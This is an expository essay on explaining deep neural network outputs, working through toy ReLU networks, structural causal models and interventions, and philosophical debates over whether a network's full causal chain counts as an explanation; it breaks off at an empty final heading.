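# Causal and interpretive explanation of deep neural network outputs

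## What a network computes, and what it would be to explain one output

A deep neural network is a mathematical function that a computer evaluates in many steps, each a multiplication, an addition or a simple nonlinear operation. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and puts out one or more numbers, such as scores for "dog" and "bear". An automatic procedure called training uses examples to set the numbers that control the steps. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to make the outputs and workings of such models understandable to people.

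People want explanations of a network's outputs for different reasons. Developers want to know whether a system works as they intended and, when it fails, where. A doctor has to decide whether to act on a diagnostic network's recommendation. Someone refused a loan typically wants to know whether the treatment was fair and what they could do differently to get a better result next time (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter 2018, *Explaining Explanations in AI*). Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, add examples from hiring, the allocation of donor organs, and bridge design, where an engineer who understands why a model rejects a configuration may find a weak point in the structure. They note that anyone with access to a network can read every number in it, but that it often remains a black box because its simple steps interact so many times.

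### How a network computes

The building block is the neuron, also called a unit, which is a small function. It takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, adds one further number (the bias), and passes the total through an activation function. For inputs x1 to xd, weights w1 to wd, bias b and activation function σ:

output = σ(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wd·xd + b)

Raising an input with a large positive weight increases the total strongly, raising one with a negative weight decreases it, and an input with a weight near zero hardly matters to this neuron. The bias sets a threshold. In an example for high-school seniors from *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026), the "dog" neuron has a bias of −5, so its weighted sum must exceed 5 before the neuron outputs anything.

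In that example, the output is zero below the threshold because the activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Other activation functions include the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, but ReLU is very common and easy to compute by hand.

Some such bend is essential because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, so without it a hundred layers could compute no more than one. With it, the same change to an input can have a large effect at some input values and none at others. Petersen and Zech prove that the functions ReLU networks can compute are exactly the continuous piecewise linear ones, which one can picture as surfaces made of flat facets that meet at creases.

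Neurons come in layers. The input layer holds the pixel values, and each neuron in a later layer computes its output from the values in the layer before it. The layers between the input and output layers are called hidden layers, and a network with several of them is called deep.

### Two networks small enough to write out

Take an image of only two pixels, x1 and x2, each with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The first network, OR, has one hidden unit:

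f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

The network's hidden unit has weights −1 and −1 and bias 1. The output step multiplies the hidden value by −1 and adds 1. The network comes from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which uses it to criticise earlier ways of computing importance scores, which are meant to measure how much each input mattered to an output.

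The second network, AND, is its natural companion:

f = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

Here the hidden unit has weights 1 and 1 and bias −1, and the output step passes the unit's value on unchanged. Both networks are shallow because each has a single hidden layer. A deep network does the same kind of arithmetic many more times.

For the all-white image (1,1), the whole computation runs as follows.

| Step | OR | AND |
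|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Inner sum | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 |
| Hidden unit | ReLU(−1) = 0 | ReLU(1) = 1 |
| Output | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |

This is the full causal chain for each output, including every weight and intermediate value. The names OR and AND fit what the networks do when each pixel is pure black or white. OR gives 0 for the all-black image and 1 for the other three, while AND gives 1 only when both pixels are white. On greys, OR gives the total brightness, capped at 1, and AND gives whatever part of the total exceeds 1. For the image (0.3, 0.4), OR gives 0.7 and AND gives 0.

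At (1,1), the white image, both networks output 1, so someone who saw only the image and the output could not tell which network produced it. Setting either pixel to 0 distinguishes them, because it leaves OR's output at 1, as Shrikumar and colleagues point out, but lowers AND's to 0.

### Training a network and running it

The five numbers in OR are easy to pick by hand. ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about fifty million, according to the survey *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018), which is too many to set without an automatic procedure.

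To follow one step of that procedure on the small network, suppose that every number in OR is right except the hidden unit's bias, which is 0.5 when it should be 1. On the all-black image, the inner sum, the hidden unit and the output are then all 0.5. The correct output is 0, so the squared error is 0.25. Calculus gives the slope of that error with respect to the bias as −1, so a small increase in the bias reduces the error by about the same amount. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the bias a small way in the direction that reduces the error. If the step is a tenth of the slope, the bias rises to 0.6, the output falls to 0.4 and the error falls to 0.16. Further steps bring the bias closer to 1.

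In practice, training adjusts all the weights and biases together, using small random batches of examples and an algorithm called backpropagation that computes the slopes efficiently. Low error on the training examples is only a means to good answers on new inputs, so developers usually hold some examples back and test the network on those. Donner and colleagues warn that a network with no error on its training examples may do worse on new ones.

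Running the network is much simpler than training it. The computer passes a new image through the layers once to produce an output, and the weights stay fixed.

The difference separates two questions an explanation might answer. "Why does this network have these weights?" is a question about training, and the answer lies in the examples and the procedure. "Why did this network give 1 for this image?" takes the weights as given. In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (2024), the philosopher Tim Räz sorts explanations by what they explain and what they draw on. He observes that the usual methods of explainable AI address the second question, since they use the trained model to explain a particular output and leave aside how it was trained. He treats this as one type of explanation among several.

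### What there is to explain

Philosophers of science call the thing to be explained the explanandum and usually treat an explanation as the answer to a why-question. In the stock example that Räz uses, the question is "Why did the window shatter?", the explanandum is the shattering, and the answer, "because someone threw a rock at it", cites a cause. In explainable AI, the explanandum is usually one trained network's output for one input, such as the 1 that OR gives for the white image.

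Even a question this narrow can mean several things. "Why 1?" doesn't specify what kind of answer would be enough. To answer "Why 1 rather than 0?", we need to know what separates the images that get 1 from the images that get 0. A still narrower question is which nearby image would have got a different output, and the two networks differ again on this. In AND, dimming either pixel by 0.1 lowers the output to 0.9, but in OR the output doesn't change until the total brightness has fallen by more than 1.

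A local explanation covers one output, and a global explanation covers the whole model, for every input it might receive. For OR, the global explanation is that the output is the total brightness, capped at 1. Anyone who knows this can work out every local explanation, which is why Räz holds that a global explanation, where people can get one, makes the local ones superfluous. For a large network they mostly cannot, because the function is too complicated to grasp, so they settle for local explanations. Mittelstadt and colleagues stress that a simplified account that is accurate around one input can mislead about others. For example, "a small change to either pixel makes no difference" is true of OR at (1,1) but false at (0.2, 0.3), where any change in total brightness changes the output.

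A post-hoc explanation is made after a model has been trained. The alternative is to choose a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree. Most of the literature is post-hoc, according to the survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), since black-box models often perform better than readable ones. Mittelstadt and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for accounts of how a model behaved rather than how it works inside. By the more common definition, which depends only on timing, even a printout of OR's arithmetic is post-hoc, so the label does not distinguish between these two very different kinds of account.

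### Two kinds of answer

One way to explain an output is to retrace its computation from the pixels through every weight and intermediate value to the result, as the table for (1,1) does. Gilpin and colleagues liken this to following the execution trace of a computer program, and note that a perfectly complete account of this kind is always possible for a neural network, because one can reveal all its operations and parameters. The explanation is causal in the plain sense that each value depends on the values before it, so a change to one carries through to those that follow. *Position* (Karimi, 2026) accordingly treats a network as a causal model whose variables are its layers and outputs.

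The other kind of answer is interpretive. It leaves out most of the computation, and may distort some of what it keeps, so that a person can grasp it. Gilpin and colleagues require such an answer to be simple enough for a person to understand and to use a vocabulary that is meaningful to that person. One example is a heatmap that colours each pixel of an image by its importance score.

For OR and AND, an explanation can be both complete and intelligible, because the chain is four lines long and anyone can check a reduced account against it. ResNet needs about ten billion arithmetic operations to classify a single image, and Gilpin and colleagues conclude that completeness and intelligibility are hard to achieve together. Much of the dispute over whether neural networks are explainable at all seems to come from this difficulty. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) traces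 the dispute to people who expect different types of explanation. Those content to learn which input features counted can say that networks are explainable, while those who want to know how the network used those features have much less basis for saying so.

A reduced account can also be easy to understand but wrong for the case at hand. "The output was 1 because both pixels were white" is a fair summary of AND at (1,1). It is misleading for OR, since one white pixel would have been enough. The sentence is equally clear in both cases, so we need the chain, or an experiment on the network, to tell which one it fits.

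## The full causal chain, and whether it is really unavailable

Most writers on explainable AI no longer expect anyone to explain an output by its full causal chain when the network is of practical size. But their concessions differ, and some are much easier to defend than others.

In its mildest form, the claim that the full causal chain is unavailable means that people could write the chain out but could not use it. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, grants that listing every function the network applied to the input would explain any prediction, but says the list would be useless to a human. Karimi thinks that tracking "billions of low-level nodes" is beyond human comprehension, but also that researchers can recover a network's own computation exactly. Gilpin and colleagues warn that the descriptions that are easiest to read often have little predictive power.

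Páez says in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that our access to the workings of an opaque model is "blocked", so nobody can give a true explanation, in the traditional sense, of its decisions. Grimsley concludes in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence* that a successful causal explanation of a deep network is probably impossible.

*Explainable AI (XAI)*, in Communications of the ACM, advises the field to "concede defeat" on finding out what the values in the hidden layers stand for. Conceding this would not make the causal chain unavailable, since we could record every value without knowing what any of them stood for.

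According to *Mechanistic?* (2024), a paper on the meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" (roughly, research into the causal mechanisms inside networks), some researchers still define their goal as finding a complete causal pathway from inputs to outputs, though they accept coarser causal accounts in place of the arithmetic.

Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben between full and partial causal explanations. A full explanation gives the entire chain of causes leading to an event and shows why the event had to happen, while a partial one gives only some of the causes. They say that people rarely if ever achieve full explanations, and that explainable AI calls for the everyday, partial kind. For example, an employee who says "my bus was cancelled and I had to walk" has explained being late, even though this leaves out most of the causal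 chain.

So settling for a partial explanation is normal. Nobody could write down the full causal history of the late employee's morning. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly point out that we could in principle describe a physical system particle by particle, but the description would be neither comprehensible nor feasible to compute. But the complete description of a network is feasible to compute, because a computer carries out every step of it each time the network runs.

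### The chain as a structural causal model

We can define a full causal chain exactly by writing the network as a structural causal model. Karimi's definition of such a model, which follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl, has four parts: outside variables, whose values come from outside the model; inner variables, whose values the model determines; an equation for each inner variable that computes it from its direct causes; and a probability distribution over the outside variables. In a network without randomness, the outside variables are the values of the particular input. Karimi uses whole layers as inner variables, but we can get a finer-grained chain by using activations, the values that individual units compute.

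For OR, with s for the inner sum and h for the hidden unit, the equations are:

s = 1 − x1 − x2

h = ReLU(s)

f = 1 − h

For the white image, the full causal chain consists of these equations and the values x1 = x2 = 1, s = −1, h = 0 and f = 1.

Writing it this way also makes clear what an intervention is. To intervene on a variable, we replace its equation with a constant and leave all the other equations alone. Pearl writes setting h to 1 as do(h = 1). On the white image, do(h = 1) lowers OR's output from 1 to 0, while do(s = −5) has no effect, because ReLU turns −5 into 0 just as it does −1. The model therefore gives the result of every possible intervention and every change to the input, as well as what actually happened.

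In most of science, people have to infer such equations from data, and Karimi lists why this is hard. There may be unmeasured common causes, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and several causal graphs may fit the same observations. None of this applies to a network whose weights we have, because the program that runs it already specifies each unit's inputs and the operations applied to them.

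### How long the chain is

OR's computation takes three multiplications, three additions and one ReLU. At one operation a second, a person could follow the whole chain in seven seconds.

ResNet-18 is a smaller version of the roughly hundred-layer ResNet whose operations Gilpin and colleagues counted. In its standard form, it sorts colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels into a thousand classes. Its first layer has 64 filters, each covering a patch of 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, for a total of 9,408 weights. The layer is a convolution, which means that it reuses the same weights across the image, here at 12,544 positions, so it needs about 118 million multiplications. All eighteen layers together have about 11.7 million weights and perform about 1.8 billion multiplications, each followed by an addition.

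A person doing one multiplication and its addition every second, without sleeping, would need about 57 years to work through ResNet-18's computation for a single photograph, or about 170 years on eight-hour days. The larger ResNet, with its ten billion operations, would take more than three hundred years of continuous work. Reading ResNet-18's weights aloud, one a second, would take four and a half months without a break.

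I doubt that the time is even the main problem.

Someone who finished the 57 years of arithmetic would have 1.8 billion correct lines and might still not know why the network classified the photograph as a dog.

### Whether size can make an output inexplicable

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) deny that any of this makes a network's output less explainable. Their "indefeasibility thesis" is that adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon does not make the phenomenon less explainable. They defend it by arguing that none of four standard philosophical accounts of explanation limits how large an explanation can be.

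The clearest case is the deductive-nomological account, associated with the philosopher Carl Hempel, which holds that an explanation is a valid argument from true premises, at least one of them a law, to a statement of what is to be explained. Erasmus and colleagues use the example of a steel bearing that moves across a table because magnets attract ferrous metals and there is a magnet nearby. If we replace the law about magnets with a longer set of laws that entails it, and add the friction of the table and the distance to the magnet, the argument is harder to follow, but it is still valid and so still explains the movement. They say the same of causal and mechanistic explanations, since a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism.

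Their main example is a system, built on ResNet-18, that assesses breast density in mammograms. Dense tissue is an independent risk factor for breast cancer. The developers trained the system on 41,479 mammograms and tested it on 8,977. It agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time across four density categories, and 87% of the time when classifying tissue only as dense or non-dense. In clinical use, the figures were 90% and 94%.

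Erasmus and colleagues sketch an explanation of this system on each of the four accounts:

| Account | What does the explaining |
|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | All the weights and connections, the values of the image, and the rule that the most probable class wins |
| Inductive-statistical | The training procedure and the training data |
| Causal-mechanical | The processing of the image in each layer, and the signals between units |
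| New mechanist | The units and layers, what they do, and the conditions at the start and end of a run |

The sketches do not all answer the same question. The statistical sketch explains why the system is usually accurate, which does not help a patient asking about one mammogram. The causal and mechanist sketches are equally true of a dense mammogram and a fatty one until someone fills in the numbers. So, of the explanations on offer, only the full causal chain, with every weight and value, explains why this image got this label.

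Erasmus and colleagues accept that hardly anyone could understand such an explanation. They argue that complexity damages understanding rather than explanation, and that people can explain things they do not understand. Philosophers who think an explanation must enlighten its audience will reject this. But both sides can agree that there is a true and complete account that people can't take in, and they then differ mainly over whether to call it an explanation. Erasmus and Brunet later extended the thesis to a fifth account of explanation, the unificationist one, on which explaining means bringing different phenomena under one account.

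### Páez's reasons for calling the chain unavailable

Páez has a more damaging reply, which is that nobody can produce the true account. *Axe the X in XAI* presents the indefeasibility thesis with a dilemma. If an explanation is just whatever produced the output, known or unknown, then every output trivially has one. If it is a text, meaning a true description that somebody could offer, then the thesis is false for deep networks. Erasmus and colleagues say that they mean texts, so the dispute depends on Páez's reasons for thinking that nobody can write one.

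One reason Páez gives for thinking the full causal chain is unavailable is that we cannot connect the weights with the features of the input. In a linear model, each input contributes independently of the others. In a network with nonlinear units, the effect of changing one input depends on the values of the rest, and the inputs pass through many such layers. This is true, but inputs also interact in a small network that computes AND on two pixels. Brightening the first pixel does nothing while the second is black, but has its full effect when the second is white. We can still write down that network's causal chain and work out the effect of any particular change. Páez has given a reason why the chain of a large network is hard to understand, but needs a reason why it is hard to obtain.

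Páez also appeals to what machine learning textbooks call the identifiability problem. Many different settings of the weights perform equally well, so we can't verify which of them produced the output. OR shows how this happens. The formula

f = 1 − 2 · ReLU(0.5 − 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2)

has different weights from OR and gives the same output for every image. No experiment on inputs and outputs could tell the two apart, and neither could any amount of training data. But identifiability is about what we can infer from data. Someone who has the network has no need to infer its weights, because they are stored in a file. ResNet-18's take up less than 50 megabytes, and a few lines of code will print them.

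The argument from randomness in Páez's earlier article has a similar weakness. Developers use randomness in selecting data and in training, so two runs of the same training procedure normally end with different weights. This makes the weights hard to explain but does not affect how the trained weights process a given image, and in *Axe the X in XAI* Páez accepts that a trained model "does not behave stochastically". In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar (2022) is pessimistic about explaining very large models but agrees that in theory we should be able to reproduce any decision and inspect it in as much detail as we like.

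Some systems do draw random numbers while running, for example to switch off randomly chosen units. Karimi treats these draws as additional outside variables, so a complete record must include them. Parallel hardware can also add numbers in a varying order, which may change the last digits of a result. Anyone who needs an exact account can save the intermediate values during the run.

Páez's next objection is that a list of weights is not a law. Hempel required laws to be general, and did not count a summary of finitely many particular facts as a law. Páez says a trained network is a custom-made device that serves one purpose, and that a description of it is a conjunction of facts about its parameters. I think this is the best of the objections, at least against the deductive account.

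OR's formula covers infinitely many images, including ones nobody has ever made, which is why Páez compares models to laws of nature, but the formula is about only one artefact.

A causal explanation, however, doesn't need a law of that kind. A clockmaker can explain why a particular clock strikes late by showing how its parts drive one another, even though there is no law of nature about that clock. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue similarly that the explanations people ask for about AI need at most the causal relationships between the variables in a given model.

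Finally, Páez argues that talk of causes inside a network is "purely analogical". On the philosopher Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical account, causal processes carry physical marks through space and time, as a moving particle does, whereas a network passes along numbers. The computer's circuits do contain real causal processes, but Páez sees no way of matching them to the arithmetic, and notes that each run may use different physical parts. He is right about the physical parts, but this matters little, because engineers routinely read values out of a computer's memory wherever they are stored. Páez also suggests that a counterfactual theory would have suited networks better than Salmon's account. On the best-known theory of this kind, James Woodward's, what matters is whether changing one variable would change another, which we can test in a network.

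### Grimsley on interventions

Grimsley denies that we can intervene on a deep network in the way causal explanation requires. Grimsley relies on Woodward's requirement that an intervention be "surgical", meaning that it changes one variable and affects the outcome only through that variable. In a study of diet and longevity, for example, a researcher who fails to hold income fixed may attribute an effect of income to diet. Grimsley argues that a deep network has so many interconnected units that nobody can disentangle the value of one from the values of the others. On this view, causal explanation fails because we cannot establish how the output depends on the parts without surgical interventions.

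It is easier to intervene on a network than on people's diets. Researchers can't easily change what people eat without changing other things in their lives. With a network, they can pause the computation, overwrite one number and let it continue, which is all that do(h = 1) requires. The unit's old value depended on many others, but the intervention cuts that dependence, so whatever changes afterwards changes because of the new value. *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli, 2022) recounts that this was already an established practice in the 1980s, when researchers deliberately interfered with small networks to see what would happen, an approach known as "network pathology".

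Grimsley also argues, more briefly, that uninterpretable systems are by definition ones whose pattern of dependence we cannot establish. The argument applies to deep networks only if they are uninterpretable in that sense, which still has to be shown.

The remaining obstacle is that there are far too many possible interventions to try them all, though any one is easy. Just 300 units, each switched either on or off, have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Researchers can therefore find out how the output depends on any part they choose to test, but they can't test every combination, and couldn't take in the whole pattern if they did.

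### Where access really is missing

So far the replies to Páez and Grimsley have depended on someone having the weights, the input and the program. Many people lack at least one of these. A customer who uses a model through a company's online service, for example, can send inputs and receive outputs but can't see the weights. For this customer Páez's argument from identifiability works, because OR and its rescaled twin would give identical outputs, and no amount of querying would show which of the two chains produced an answer.

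A loan applicant rejected by a bank's model usually has even less access, seeing one output with no chance to try other inputs. The company itself may lose the causal chain if it replaces the model and deletes the old weights, or if it never stores the input. Mittelstadt and colleagues ask what records such systems must keep for people to be able to contest decisions afterwards. Owners, courts or regulators could remove all of these barriers. The barriers do not depend on the depth of the network, since a company could hide a two-line formula just as well.

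Sarkar points out that developers may withhold training data from users for reasons of privacy or intellectual property, or even destroy the data. Much of the explanation for why a network has the weights it has would then be unavailable. When the data are available, their size is again a problem. Sarkar estimates that one person would need over forty years of eight-hour days to check the labels of the 14 million images in ImageNet, a standard research collection, at thirty seconds an image.

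### What is lost

Zerilli distinguishes three grades of access to a system, which help to say what people lose when a network becomes large.

- **Tractability:** the system consists entirely of definite, computable operations. Every technical system has this, which is why Zerilli, following another author, describes even an opaque network as a "mathematical glass box".
- **Intelligibility:** a person can inspect the system part by part and see what each part contributes, though perhaps not all at once.
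- **Fathomability:** a person can contemplate the whole model at once, or at least take an input and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.

A simple linear regression, which multiplies a few inputs by weights and adds them up, is tractable, intelligible and fathomable. A list of rules can be tractable and intelligible but too long to be fathomable. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-18 are only tractable, and Zerilli puts human beings in the same class.

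In these terms, Camburu's concession is correct. The 57 years are enough to show that ResNet-18 is not fathomable. The loss of intelligibility comes instead from interactions between inputs, and more patience would not restore it. Páez's claim that access is "blocked" implies that large networks are not even tractable to the people who hold them, which is false.

Zerilli attributes the loss of intelligibility to nonlinearity combined with a very large number of features. Both are needed. OR, for example, is nonlinear but easy to follow. Zerilli also says that the opacity of neural networks is in a sense "in-principle", but gives as the reason that disentangling the interactions is "practically impossible", which is a weaker claim. Showing that no one could ever understand a network would require showing that it has no shorter accurate description. The vision scientist David Marr thought that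 some processes were like this, and described them as ones "whose interaction is its own simplest description". OR is not one of them, since "total brightness, capped at 1" replaces its three equations without loss. It is an open question how much of a large network's computation has a shorter description, and researchers looking for coarser causal accounts are trying to answer it.

Tractability is useful because a computer can follow the causal chain where a person can't. Gilpin and colleagues describe one method that relies on this, in which researchers run a network repeatedly with different parts of an image covered to find out which parts influence the output. A computer can test thousands of covered patches in an afternoon, but each one would take a person another 57 years by hand.

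## What "interpretation" means, and why researchers turned to it

Because the full causal chain is too much for a person to follow, researchers in explainable AI look for something shorter, and they usually call the work of producing it interpretation. But writers use the word for at least four different activities, and they don't always use the same name for the same object. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, call a heatmap an "explanation", while Erasmus and colleagues call it an "interpretation". Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, defines both interpretability and explainability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision.

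### Translating a unit into a picture

Montavon and colleagues define interpretation as translating something abstract in a model, such as the unit whose value stands for "dog", into a domain that people can make sense of, like images or text. A long list of numbers that encodes a word does not qualify, nor does text in unknown symbols.

Their main technique is activation maximisation, in which a computer searches for the input image that most strongly produces a given class. It looks for the image x that maximises

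log p(class | x) − λ‖x‖²

where p is the probability the network gives to the class, ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets how strongly the search prefers pixel values near zero. The result is a prototype, a picture of what the network responds to.

The search is easy to do by hand on OR and AND if we treat their outputs as probabilities. For any λ between 0 and 0.5, OR's prototype is the mid-grey image (0.5, 0.5), which has the smallest penalty of all images with an output of 1. AND's prototype is the white image (1, 1). So the prototypes differ, although both networks output 1 for white.

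With photographs, this method gives mostly grey images with a few edges, which often look unnatural. To get more realistic ones, researchers replace the penalty with a model of what real images look like, known as an "expert". Montavon and colleagues compared versions of the search on a network that reads handwritten digits. The network classified every prototype with full certainty, but the prototypes looked sharp and realistic only when an expert or an image generator guided the search.

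They warn that an expert that fits its data too closely can hide a network's failures. For the two small networks, suppose the expert was trained only on images with pure black and white pixels, most of them all white. The search then returns the white image for both OR and AND, which hides the difference between them.

Montavon and colleagues want what they call a functional understanding, which covers how a network behaves but not its inner workings. Another approach is to translate the hidden units into words. In OR, the hidden unit's value is the amount by which the total brightness falls short of 1, so "missing light" is a fair name for it. That name is easy to find because we can see the whole formula, but naming the units of a deep network is much harder. The article in Communications of the ACM advised the field to give up this kind of translation.

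### Turning one explanation into an easier one

Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as something one does to an explanation to get a more understandable one. On this view, a list of every weight and value already explains a network's output, and interpretation starts from that explanation. They sort interpretations by three pairs of terms, which we can apply to OR's output of 1 for the white image.

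| Kind | What it means | Example for OR |
|---|---|---|
| Partial | The new explanation still explains the same fact | "The total brightness is 2, and the network caps it at 1, so the output is 1" |
| Total | Every part changes, including the fact to be explained | "There was enough light, so the detector reported light" |
| Global | The explanation covers the whole range of cases | "The output is the total brightness, capped at 1" |
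| Local | The new explanation covers only some of the cases that the old one did | "If the total brightness is at least 1, the output is 1" |
| Isomorphic | The new explanation matches the old one exactly, in other terms | The smaller of x1 + x2 and 1 |
| Approximative | The new explanation gives similar results | One third plus half the total brightness |

Here, an explanation is "local" relative to a broader one. Newton's law of gravitation explains the forces between every pair of planets. A version that mentions only the Earth explains just the forces between the Earth and each other planet, so it is local relative to the full law.

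A total interpretation replaces one explanation with a different explanation of a different fact, so it is unclear why understanding the second should help anyone understand the first. Erasmus and colleagues answer that the two must be suitably related, for example by approximation or isomorphism. They add that even an exact match does not guarantee understanding, since a person may understand an English sentence but not its translation.

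Distillation shows how one of the two relations can hold without the other. Researchers run a network on many inputs and train a simpler model, often a decision tree, to reproduce its outputs. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, typically each about one feature. On black and white images, a tree can reproduce OR exactly by testing whether the first pixel is white and, if not, whether the second is. On grey images, OR's output changes gradually, and the tree has to approximate it with flat steps. To stay within 0.05 of OR's output everywhere, the tree needs at least 162 end points. Erasmus and colleagues report the same pattern for useful networks, whose distilled trees tend to be very large. As the tree gets closer to the network, its only remaining advantage is that some people find trees familiar.

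### Putting a simpler model in the network's place

Páez also recommends simple models such as trees, but as a replacement for explanations that Páez believes nobody can give. Such an interpretive model stands in for the network without having to be literally true of it, just as a subway map can change the distances between stations as long as it shows the right lines, stations and intersections.

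The last row of the table above is a stand-in for OR:

g = 1/3 + (x1 + x2)/2

This formula has the smallest average squared difference from OR, over all possible images, of any formula that only weights and adds the pixels. It correctly treats the two pixels alike and gives a higher output for a brighter image. But it gives 4/3 for the white image, a value OR never produces. It also implies that dimming one white pixel by 0.1 would lower the output by 0.05, when OR's output would not change.

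Páez sets three conditions for a suitable stand-in: it must fit the original model well enough, users must have enough information about its limits, and the intended users must be able to understand it. The formula for OR is typically off by about 0.12, which may be good enough for some purposes. Its users would also need to know that it is off by a third on the all-black and all-white images. Whether they can understand it has to be tested by experiment, and Páez says there are very few experiments. In one that Páez cites, people did better with decision tables than with trees or rules, but the examples were very simple and all 51 participants were graduate business students.

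Mittelstadt and colleagues see the resemblance between stand-ins and scientific models as a drawback, because everyday explanations are not like scientific models, but Páez sees it as an advantage.

### Understanding in the sense of Dilthey and Jaspers

The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey wrote in 1894, "Nature we explain, but psychic life we understand." The psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers brought this distinction into medicine in *General Psychopathology* (1913). For Jaspers, explaining means connecting facts from the outside through regularities found in repeated experience, as the natural sciences do. Understanding means putting oneself in another person's situation and grasping how one mental event arises from another.

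This kind of understanding can feel immediately evident and still be false. In Jaspers's example, gloomy autumn weather makes suicide seem understandable, yet more people kill themselves in spring.

Philosophers of medicine have since proposed using both approaches for medical AI. Experts would explain a system by looking for general causal rules in its behaviour. Most doctors and patients can't do this, but they can still understand a good deal from the system's training history and from comparing it with how people learn. For example, someone who knows that a skin-cancer program was trained only on photographs of white patients can see why it might do badly on Black patients, just as a dermatologist with the same training would.

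Their main case is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. For stomach cancer, it agreed with teams of doctors in Asian countries as little as 29.9% of the time. The low agreement makes sense given that IBM trained the system in the United States, with much of the input from one New York hospital, and that surgery and drug guidelines for stomach cancer differ between the United States and countries such as China and Korea.

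The OR network is a good test of whether a network contains anything to understand in Jaspers's sense, that is, by putting ourselves in another's place. Anyone can understand the purpose Shrikumar and colleagues had in choosing a network whose output stops rising, since they were criticising earlier importance scores. No purpose connects the hidden unit's 0 to the output of 1, which follows because 1 minus 0 is 1.

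Training changes this less than one might expect. When gradient descent raises a faulty bias from 0.5 to 0.6, it computes a slope and changes a number. If we say that the network has learned from its mistake, we are drawing an analogy with ourselves.

In the Watson case, too, our understanding is of the habits of American doctors. The further claim that those habits produced the disagreement is an ordinary causal hypothesis, which IBM could have tested by retraining the system on Korean cases. The philosophers who propose it acknowledge that it could be wrong, since differences in how common certain mutations are might explain the disagreement instead.

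They also concede that current models seem to have no point of view for anyone to enter. It may be useful to treat a system as if it had beliefs and goals, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called taking the intentional stance, but doing so does not give the system a point of view. If a system turned out to have an inner life, Jaspers's sense would apply to it directly. Until then, this sort of understanding is a good way to come up with hypotheses about a network, but a poor way to confirm them.

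On another reading, Jaspers contrasts two kinds of causal claim. Explaining gives general rules, while understanding traces how one event arose from another on a particular occasion. Networks allow plenty of understanding in this sense. For example, intervening on OR's hidden unit shows what one output depended on. But this is just a causal explanation of a single case, and calling it understanding adds nothing to the structural causal model.

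### The causes people ask for

The argument for reduced accounts has so far been that the full chain is too long. Miller argues that people wouldn't want the full chain even if it were short.

Miller reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. One of the main findings is that people select one or two causes of an event from a sometimes infinite number, with predictable biases, and rarely expect the complete cause. Miller also finds that explanations are social, in that the explainer fits them to what the listener seems to believe, and that citing causes works better than citing probabilities.

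Miller most stresses the finding that why-questions are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls the thing that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that too.

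Contrast makes explanations shorter. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. To explain why a picture was labeled a spider rather than a beetle, you only need to point out that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. Without the comparison, the explanation would have to cover every feature that makes something a spider.

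For AND, the answer to "Why does the white image get 1 when the image (1,0) gets 0?" is that the second pixel is white in the white image and black in (1,0). The same question has no answer for OR, because both images get 1.

Miller therefore argues that extracting and displaying a causal chain is not enough to explain something. Miller calls this step causal attribution and says that with AI models it is often the easiest part of the problem, because the causes are already available in the model. Most lay users could not interpret such a chain, however it was presented. *Explainable AI* (2017), which Miller wrote with colleagues, points out how much of this work on human explanation the field could use.

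The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, whom Miller discusses, hold that some why-questions have no foil. They say people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, to see how it fits into the world, and that the answer must then follow an unbroken causal chain. Mittelstadt and colleagues report David-Hillel Ruben's view that traditional theories of explanation can deal with contrast well enough, but they still recommend contrastive explanations for AI because they are simpler to produce than complete ones.

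People often leave the foil unsaid. Reading "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not P?" doesn't help, since Lipton showed that answering this question still requires all the causes. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes one solution for robots that plan their actions, which is to use as the foil any plan the person would have expected. The explanation then gives only the relevant differences between the robot's model of the task and the person's.

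Páez warns that researchers in explainable AI often confuse two kinds of answer by calling both contrastive explanations. An answer to "Why 1 rather than 0?" states facts about what happened, such as that the second pixel was white. The answer to "What would have to change for the output to be 0?" is hypothetical.

Miller's survey is strong evidence about what people ask for and accept, but much weaker evidence about what is true of a network. Most of the research it covers concerns how people explain everyday events and each other's behaviour. Miller even suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation might sometimes be better if the goal is to make people trust a system, but someone deciding whether to act on a diagnosis has reason to object.

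### Programs that printed their reasoning

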